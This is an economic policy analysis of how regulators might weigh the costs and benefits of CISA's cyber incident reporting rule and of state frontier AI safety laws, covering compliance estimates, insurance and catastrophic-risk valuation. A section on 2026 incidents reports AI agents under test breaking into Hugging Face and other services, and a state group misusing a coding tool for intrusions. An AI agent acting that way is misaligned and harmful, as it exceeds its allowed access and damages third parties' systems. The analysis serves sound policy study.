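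Aviation has a longer history of learning from incidents than cybersecurity. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger. This supports the idea that one company can learn from what goes wrong at another, but also suggests that many reports of minor incidents may change nothing.

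### When attackers go elsewhere

Aviation differs from computer security in one important way. A faulty part doesn't respond when airlines learn how to detect it, whereas a criminal who finds one company protected can try another, or look for a new weakness. An analyst should count only the net reduction:

net avoided loss = loss from blocked attacks − loss from the attacks that replace them

Suppose that in 60% of the 160 blocked attacks, the attacker hits another American organization instead and does the same damage. The rule then prevents a net 64 attacks, and the break-even loss per attack rises from $1.5 million to $3.8 million. If the attacker moves to a hospital with weaker defenses, the new attack could do more harm than the blocked one would have. An attack that moves to a company abroad still counts as an avoided loss in the main American analysis, which leaves out foreign effects.

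*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of adaptation among websites that sell attacks designed to overwhelm other websites with traffic. When police closed a single seller, attacks fell only briefly. A coordinated FBI operation against many sellers in December 2018 reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. An analyst who assumed the initial drop was permanent would have greatly overstated the benefit.

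Attackers don't always find another target, though. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the cases it examined, while nearby places also became safer in 27%. Displacement could be more common online, because an attacker can reach a new victim without traveling. But attackers must still spend time and money developing a new method when a warning makes an old one useless.

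### How much cybercrime costs the country

An agency might avoid pricing each incident by calculating what share of total national losses the rule must prevent to justify its cost, but estimates of those losses vary widely.

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* (2025) puts reported losses at $16.6 billion for 2024, or about 0.06% of national output. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) estimates that the cost in 2016 was between $57 billion and $109 billion, or 0.3% to 0.6% of output. A 2025 British government estimate of £14.7 billion a year, or about 0.5% of output, is much closer to the council's share than to the FBI's.

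The two American figures measure different things. The FBI adds up the losses that victims report, and much of the total is money that individuals lose to investment scams and other fraud. For ransomware, it leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of outside specialists. As a result, more than 3,000 ransomware complaints in 2024 totaled only about $12.5 million. The council estimated losses for the whole economy, including those from unreported attacks. It used falls in share prices after news of an attack, which reflect expected future losses, such as those from stolen designs, and it allowed for harm to other firms that do business with the victim.

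To cover its cost, the rule would have to prevent about 1.5% of losses based on the FBI's total, or 0.2% to 0.4% based on the council's. Based on the FBI's figure for ransomware alone, the rule could never break even, because it costs about 20 times that amount. None of these totals covers the same incidents as CIRCIA. The FBI's includes frauds against individuals that the rule would do little to stop, and the council's includes attacks on companies outside the 16 sectors.

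Transfers also complicate both totals. A ransom is a transfer from the victim to a criminal, but an American analysis should count it as a loss if the criminal is abroad, because the country loses the money.

### Duplicate reports and the burden on firms

Industry's main objection is that organizations already report the same incidents to other agencies. CISA counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements, and every state has its own data breach law. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes, for example, that defense contractors must report to the Defense Department within 72 hours and that publicly traded companies must disclose serious incidents to investors within four days. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, urged CISA in its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644 (April 4, 2024)* to avoid redundant reports and concentrate on the organizations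 and incidents that matter most. In *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block likewise said that the proposal expanded reporting without harmonizing it with existing duties.

CISA responded with an exception for organizations that give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. It applies only if CISA has a sharing agreement with that agency. CISA said it couldn't yet estimate the savings. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

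On CISA's figures, duplication costs little. All the reports together take about $10 million a year in staff time, so removing every duplicate would save less than that. But hourly wages may understate the cost of staff time in the first 72 hours, when the people who can write the report may also be trying to contain the attack. If reporting slows them down, the attack could do more damage. Duplication also reduces the rule's benefit, because CISA learns nothing new from a report that another agency would have passed on.

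The objection about total cost is stronger than CISA's figures suggest. They imply that an average covered organization would spend about $3,200 through 2033, mostly on reading the rule and keeping records. But lawyers are already advising clients to do much more. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) recommends that they rewrite their response plans, review arrangements with suppliers and consider rehearsing an attack under outside counsel's direction. If each covered organization spent an extra $5,000 on such preparations, the cost would rise by about $1.6 billion, more than CISA's whole estimate for industry. Some of that spending would also help organizations handle attacks better, a benefit CISA hasn't counted either.

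Others think the rule should cover more organizations. Josh Corman, a security specialist, told The Record that "even a five-person company" could comply, and that the government most needs information from small providers of essential services. The proposal covers only hospitals with more than 100 beds, which he said would leave out most medical facilities.

CISA could have used break-even amounts to help decide the rule's scope. It considered dropping the criterion that covers organizations based on their size, which would have saved up to about $27 million a year. It kept the criterion because it believed the benefits of including these organizations "far exceed" the savings, but it had no estimate of those benefits. At Cyentia's average loss per attack, their reports would have to prevent about one attack a year to break even. Keeping records for two years instead of six months costs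 $18 million a year, so the extra 18 months would have to prevent an average attack about every 17 months.

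## Frontier AI: who reviews safety requirements and what they are said to cost

CISA estimated what its proposed reporting rule would cost the organizations covered, but put no dollar value on the benefits. The American states that have passed safety laws for frontier AI seem to have had no estimate of either the cost to companies or the dollar value of the benefits. California's legislators saw estimates of the state's own spending, but New York and Illinois do not appear to have published even that. Most published estimates of what AI rules cost companies are for rules on privacy, discrimination and similar matters, which have little to do with frontier safety.

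### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. According to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

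Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that covers its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The Governor of California (2025) said when he signed the law in September 2025 that it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry grow.

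New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were too broad and vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the framework and transparency report as now essentially the same in both states. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

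Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists much the same duties as in California and New York, plus an annual audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance, which neither of those states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

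The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, summarize its training data and have a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is among the most capable. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

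In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, unlike the mandatory rules that governments review.

| Law | In force from | Annual outside audit | Official figures on costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | The state's own spending |
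| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Apparently none |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | From 2028 | Apparently none |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | No | A 2021 assessment that predates these duties |

### What legislators knew about the cost

Agencies usually have to analyze the rules they write, a requirement that usually doesn't apply to legislatures writing laws. A legislature's budget committee typically looks at how a bill would affect the government's own spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million planning the public computing cluster that the bill proposed. The committee noted that an hour of courtroom time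 costs about $1,000. It gave no figure for what developers would spend or for any harm the bill would prevent.

The committee analyzed the July 2025 version of the bill, which required annual outside audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the attorney general. In September the legislature dropped the audits and moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Senate's analysis of the final bill repeated the Justice Department's estimate, which included the cost of reviewing incident reports, and gave no estimate for the office that would now review them. Even the estimate of the state's own costs was therefore out of date when legislators took their final vote.

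New York charges large developers for the cost of running its program, in shares that the Department of Financial Services will set. This spares the state budget but doesn't lower the program's cost to society, because officials spend the same hours on it either way. The department can also write detailed rules under the act. New York agencies must publish an impact statement with their proposed rules, so the state may eventually estimate what developers will pay.

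Both states had some evidence about the baseline. The Secure AI Project, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told California's legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". New York's legislature wrote into its amendments that the major developers already publish frameworks, though not all of them disclose enough. If that is right, the laws cost little, but they also prevent little harm unless companies would otherwise weaken or abandon their voluntary precautions. Much of the laws' value would then lie in preventing this, and neither state tried to estimate how likely it was.

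Illinois's audits add more to what companies already do. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. State representative Daniel Didech replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what an audit would cost. Without standards, an auditor could satisfy the law with a brief review of documents or spend months testing a company's controls, so anyone estimating the cost would have to state which they assumed.

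### The hours needed to fill in a federal survey

The official estimate closest to these state laws comes from a federal rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have made companies report every quarter on their most advanced models and computing clusters, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

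Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and thought that up to 15 companies would have to respond. If all 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year. The department didn't convert the hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California assessment that Rinehart cites, the survey would cost the industry about $500,000 a year, or about $33,500 per company.

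Rinehart prompted three language models to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate how many hours complying with the Commerce rule would take in the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He did the same for two California privacy rules and concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. His results for the Commerce rule don't support that conclusion, because one model's estimate was lower than the department's and another's was only 14% higher. A language model's estimate is also weak evidence of how long the work takes. Rinehart had no record of actual hours to check the models against, and he calls all the estimates "heroic".

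His better evidence is about how agencies produce their figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018 and found that many rested on the judgment of individual staff members. Agencies had little process for checking an estimate once a requirement was in place. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, including TechNet, told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At the lawyers' rate, that is about 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, more than the department expected for the entire industry.

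The auditors found that one agency had underestimated the cost of its paperwork by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated the time its paperwork took by more than 12 million hours. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that agencies' forecasts of total cost were more often too high than too low. Trade groups have a reason to give high figures, but they know more than the department about how their members handle such surveys.

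The disagreement hardly matters for a frontier developer, because even $815,500 is less than 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue above which the strictest state duties apply. A rule with costs this small needs to prevent very little harm to break even. The more serious reason to think official figures are too low is that they cover only the time spent answering the survey, not any testing or security work a company might do because the government was asking.

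### Estimates for other kinds of AI rules

California did a much fuller analysis of rules on privacy, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. State law requires an economic assessment when an agency proposes a major regulation, and economists at a consultancy and a state university prepared this one. They interviewed people in industry and calculated costs by multiplying hours by wages and by the number of businesses. They estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. The first-year cost would be $89 million, $177 million or $354 million, depending on whether a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses had to do one. The economists used the average of the three, $207 million.

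| Rule | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | No estimate |
| Privacy risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The assessment also included a dollar estimate of the cybercrime that the rules would prevent, whereas the legislature's analyses of SB 53 included no dollar estimate for any kind of prevented harm. But the assessed rules protect consumers' data and let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so the assessment provides no direct evidence of the cost of testing a frontier model.

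Rinehart criticizes the economists for averaging the three scenarios, and argues that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour. Both points are fair, but his ten-year totals appear to be ten times too high. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but $207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine add up to less than $0.8 billion, even before discounting. His totals for automated decisions and for the language models' estimates seem to contain the same error. His upper figure of $74 billion for risk assessments should probably be about $7.4 billion.

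The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment compared five ways of regulating AI. It estimated that meeting the requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's safety or fundamental rights, would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. The total cost depends on how many systems count as high-risk, and a study supporting the assessment assumed, without explaining why, that 10% of firms would be affected. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by how people use them. The European Parliament and member governments later added duties for general-purpose models, so the assessment couldn't have included the cost of those duties.

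Britain commissioned a study before deciding whether to regulate. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared a new central AI regulator with changes to the rules of existing regulators. Under a central regulator, a large AI company would pay about £28,000 to bring one high-risk product into compliance, or about £283,000 for ten. A small company would pay about £68,000 for two. The consultants assumed that companies would pass half the cost on to customers, and that some would cut research or leave the market.

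Frontier Economics left out part of the cost. After allowing for higher prices and less research, the study treats the remaining compliance cost as a transfer from shareholders, like a tax on profits. But a company that pays an engineer to document a product uses up time that society could have used for something else.

The consultants concluded that it was impossible to value the total harm regulation would prevent, because nobody could say how many harmful outcomes each option would stop. The harms they considered were discrimination, manipulation and online abuse. As an illustration, they used an estimate that workplace discrimination costs Britain £127 billion a year. If AI caused 1% of that and a rule prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be over £100 million a year. They could have used this figure in a break-even calculation, but they kept it separate from the modeled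 costs and warned readers not to look at the numbers alone. The study covers AI companies in general, so like the European assessment it isn't an estimate for frontier safety rules.

### Paperwork, testing, security and delay

A frontier safety law can impose four quite different costs, and the published estimates cover only the first:

| Cost | What the developer does | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
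| Paperwork | Writes frameworks and reports, answers regulators | 280 to 1,140 hours per company, for the Commerce survey |
| Testing | Checks models for dangerous abilities, pays auditors | None for these laws |
| Security | Protects the model's weights from theft | None for these laws |
| Delay | Releases a model later, in a weaker form or not at all | None for these laws |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting them can require new equipment, guards and limits on which employees have access, so it may cost far more than describing those precautions in a framework. Compliance costs can also be large in the nuclear industry. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites an estimate that, when a nuclear plant is built, quality-control requirements account for 23% of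 what the concrete costs and 41% of what the steel costs.

The American state laws let the developer decide much of this spending. They require a company to describe how it tests and protects its models and to follow that description, but they don't prescribe particular tests or security measures. Under New York's law, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An analyst therefore can't estimate the cost from the law alone, and would have to read each company's framework and work out which steps it would have taken anyway. Companies also have a reason to promise less, since the law can penalize them for breaking any promise they make.

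Similar reasoning applies to the cost of delay. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so the report itself need not delay the release. But if a company's framework commits it to hold back a dangerous model, the law makes that commitment enforceable. The resulting delay is a cost of the law only if the company would otherwise have broken the commitment.

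Direct spending can be a poor guide to the cost of delay. Federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before major projects, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites government figures that a statement costs $250,000 to $2 million and takes an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. For a large power line or a mine, that delay can easily cost more than the statement. Rules can also keep products off the market altogether. A working paper found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear, which reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third. Some of those apps may have misused people's data, so an analyst would also have to count the harm avoided.

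### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

AI systems can already do some of the work that these laws require, and some frontier developers use AI to search their models for flaws. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future systems will do much more of this work, including running safety tests, looking for weaknesses in other models, drafting transparency reports and answering regulators' questions. If the cost of compliance falls as AI improves, an estimate based on today's staff hours will overstate what companies pay later.

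The paper suggests writing this into law with an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In its example, a law restricts exports of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect only after the government finds that an automated test can identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, at a cost of at most $10,000 per model. This would cap the cost for smaller companies, which couldn't afford to have human experts test every model.

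The paper acknowledges that a trigger like this reduces the risk of regulating too early but increases the risk of regulating too late. Models that can help make a pathogen might arrive years before a test that reliably identifies them. The rule would then be suspended when it could prevent the most harm. Governments would also have to check that companies couldn't manipulate the test, which adds a cost.

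Automation is also likely to save the least where costs are highest. Drafting reports is easy to automate, but it was already cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue. Guarding a data center takes people and equipment, some safety tests depend on human experts, and software cannot shorten a six-month waiting period. Faster AI progress could even make the wait more costly, because a company would fall further behind in the same six months. The argument that automation will lower compliance costs is strongest for testing, which could become both cheaper and more thorough, and for smaller developers that have no compliance staff.

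### Could a federal review block a frontier AI rule?

OIRA has no authority over state laws, but a federal agency that wanted to impose similar duties would have to get its rule through OIRA's review and then defend it in court. Until 2024, there was good reason to think a weak cost-benefit analysis would seldom stop such a rule. Agencies withdrew only about 6% of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally returned fewer than 1%. Many analyses were too incomplete for anyone to use against a rule. Of 167 economically significant rules issued from 2015 to 2018, only 37 had analyses that quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA's staff of about 50 rarely stopped a rule that the president wanted.

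These percentages probably understate OIRA's influence, because they leave out rules that agencies weakened during review or never proposed because they expected trouble. Agencies also withdraw rules for reasons unrelated to the analysis.

Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and the government usually wins about 70% of the cases, although by July 2019 the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its cases. Judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but when they review the analysis they have mostly asked only whether the agency reasonably explained its choices. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial rule that required companies to provide data, although the regulator had put no number on its value in preventing crises. The court wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a law professor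 who once headed OIRA, has argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a break-even analysis. A frontier AI agency could make the same argument about catastrophes.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The decision concerns an agency's legal authority, which may be a bigger problem for AI rules than cost-benefit analysis. Congress hasn't passed a law telling an agency to regulate frontier models, and the Commerce Department based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Judges are now freer to decide that such an old statute doesn't authorize the rule. Courts have also become less tolerant of agencies that neglect either costs or benefits, as in the 2026 decision against the merger notification rule.

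President Trump's 2025 orders on independent commissions and regulatory budgets made the White House review harder to pass too. The first version of the budget, from 2017, seems to have blocked few rules. The Government Accountability Office found that three of the five agencies it examined hadn't postponed any rules because of it, although the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects. A frontier AI rule with strong White House support could probably proceed under the current budget, but one that mattered only to the agency proposing it could easily be set aside.

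The outcome also depends on what the rule requires. A reporting rule that costs $500,000 a year is far below the $100 million threshold for a full analysis, and its cost would be easy to offset under the budget. A rule that could delay a model's release by months might exceed the threshold, and the agency would then need a full analysis. Companies could supply dollar figures for their lost revenue, while the agency might have only a description of the catastrophe it hoped to prevent. Courts tolerate unquantified benefits, but that would help the agency less in this case, because it would find it harder to explain why a benefit with no dollar value outweighs a large cost in dollars.

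No mandatory safety rule for frontier AI is likely to reach OIRA for now, since the administration has chosen a voluntary accord. If a later president wanted one, cost-benefit analysis alone would probably not stop it, but could push the agency toward requiring reports, whose costs are easy to estimate, and away from requiring precautions that might delay a release.

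## Frontier AI: the losses a review could count

The AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois seem to have passed without any dollar estimate of the harm they would prevent. An agency could start such an estimate with the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, although almost nobody has published what those cost. Losses from misuse of AI models are harder to estimate, because some of the attacks would have happened anyway. There is no record of a catastrophe to draw on, only experts' opinions about how likely one is. Yet the result of a review would depend largely on its estimate of catastrophic losses, because the recorded losses are small.

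### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By the end of the month OpenAI had found four more services that its agents had breached, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be others (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). Anthropic then investigated its own models and found three similar but unrelated cases.

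The only published cost seems to be that of OpenAI's investigation. The company ran GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for a total of 3 million hours to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three specialists told Forlini that the computing time was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and she thought $7 million was a safe guess.

| Loss | Who bore it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
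| Investigating the breach | OpenAI | $4–15 million |
| Slower research and paused training | OpenAI and its customers | Apparently none |
| Repairs and staff time at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Apparently none |
| Damage at four other services | Their owners and users | Apparently none |
| Damage in Anthropic's three cases | The organizations affected | Apparently none |

OpenAI may have taken the GPU time from its research budget instead of buying more, but the time would still have a cost because the company could have used it for something else. If customers would have bought the time, the loss is closer to the retail price. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on computing, so $7 million of GPU time would sell for about $23 million.

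In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and one of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. A review should treat these delays according to their cause. If an incident forces a company to stop training, a rule that prevents the incident also avoids the cost of the pause, just as preventing a reactor accident avoids the shutdown that follows. The shelved release belongs in the baseline because OpenAI held the model back voluntarily after its own tests.

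Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is a demand and doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost. If OpenAI provided the computing, that would be a transfer, although Hugging Face wants to use it for better cyber defenses, which could have their own benefits.

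Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that the company, which has about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the wish to fight the largest AI developers in court (reported in Russian in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). A separate lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). When victims can't afford to sue, a developer doesn't pay for the damage it causes and has less reason to prevent it, which is the kind of market failure an agency would cite to justify a rule.

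The two companies disclosed eight intrusions in all. In the Cyentia Institute's data on cyber incidents, which CISA cited for its reporting rule, a typical incident costs $266,000, while the average is about $25 million. The eight intrusions would have cost about $2 million in total at the typical figure, or $200 million at the average. The lower total is probably closer, because a few enormous losses raise the average, but nobody can tell until the victims publish what they lost.

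### Losses from misuse

Criminals and governments can also use AI models to do harm. Anthropic described one case in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its public share offering. In September 2025, it found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organizations worldwide, with "a limited number of successful intrusions", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

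To value a rule against misuse, an analyst would need to know how many attacks depend on the model:

avoided misuse loss = total losses from attacks × share that would not occur without AI models × share of those that the rule prevents

The middle term is the hardest to estimate. A state-sponsored group could have attacked the same 30 organizations without Anthropic's tool, perhaps more slowly. The last term must allow for attackers who switch to another developer's model when one company blocks them.

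The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. Suppose that AI models now account for 5% of a loss that size, and that a rule prevents 5% of AI's share. The rule would avoid losses of $140 million to $270 million a year. Both percentages are invented. If each were 2%, the rule would avoid $23 million to $44 million.

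Weapons are a larger concern than ordinary cybercrime. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its most capable models could help people who want dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards could fail. It describes this as a possibility, so an analyst has no loss to count and has to start from a probability.

### Jones's estimate for existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year to remove it could be worthwhile.

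Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, though he adds that nobody thinks this was necessarily the right amount.

Since spending might not remove the whole risk, Jones built a model of how much it achieves. In his main case, AI has a one-time 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, and spending another year's GDP halves what is left again:

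remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

Jones gives no value to future generations in the model. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With half the initial risk, the best share is 8.3%. If he adds one future generation the size of today's population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

He also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

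These shares seem too high for the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The shares are probably too high because the model measures the value of life in single years of income but spending against ten years of income, which understates the cost of spending by a factor of ten.

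Under the main case's assumptions, even a small amount of spending would cost more than it is worth. Spending the first 1% of a year's GDP costs $850 per person and lowers the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.5%. Large spending can still be reasonable, because Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the case for spending 1% of GDP needs either a risk well above 1% or a cheaper way to reduce it. The assumption that spending a full year's GDP, some $31 trillion, removes only half of the removable risk is a guess, and a well-chosen rule might reduce the risk far more per dollar.

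Jones also applies the value of a statistical life to a large risk, where it may not hold. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times larger.

Another objection, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that Jones assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If such a system gained from cooperating with people, the 1% would be too high.

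Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if its probability is only about 1%, which they describe as the very bottom of the range among AI experts. But they assume that the payment makes a good outcome certain. Their result estimates what safety is worth, so an agency would still need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk.

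### What insurers could reveal

An agency could use an insurance premium to see how large people with money at stake think a risk is. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance each year, an insurer needs at least $1 billion a year to cover it. No such price seems to exist for the largest AI losses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

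Anthropic's prospectus also lists lawsuits as a risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but the threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it may cause. The blogger thezvi counts about $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the company could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster. But a million deaths at $13 million each would come to $13 trillion, and the company would bear only about 1% of that loss.

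A disaster at one developer would also hurt others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety has little reason to count its rivals' losses. An agency should count them, but only to the extent that society as a whole loses, since customers who leave one AI company may buy the same service from another.

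*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when buying insurance makes companies safer. Insurance can make a company less careful (moral hazard) because someone else pays for its accidents. But an insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behavior and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers don't punish a company for those as they would for a faulty product.

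Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear on its own, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes requiring the major developers to insure against them, ideally through a single specialized insurer they own jointly. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't pay for the research.

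Even if insurance were compulsory, the premium could understate the expected loss. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American law caps what reactor owners must pay after a nuclear accident at the insurance the industry can obtain, but the cap doesn't limit the damage. If a policy covered only the first $10 billion of a $100 billion AI disaster with a 1% annual chance, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year, so an analyst who used the premium to estimate it would miss nine-tenths of the loss.

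### An invented audit rule

The following review uses invented numbers. Suppose a federal rule makes ten frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, and each spends $20 million a year on the audit, for a total compliance cost of $0.2 billion a year. Delay costs nothing if the auditors finish while developers are still testing their models, but $2 billion a year if developers have to hold back finished models.

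Dividing the annual cost by the loss from the event gives the break-even cut in its annual probability:

| Event | Loss | Break-even cut, compliance cost only | Break-even cut, with delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disaster | $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |
| One million deaths at $13 million each | $13 trillion | 0.0015 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |

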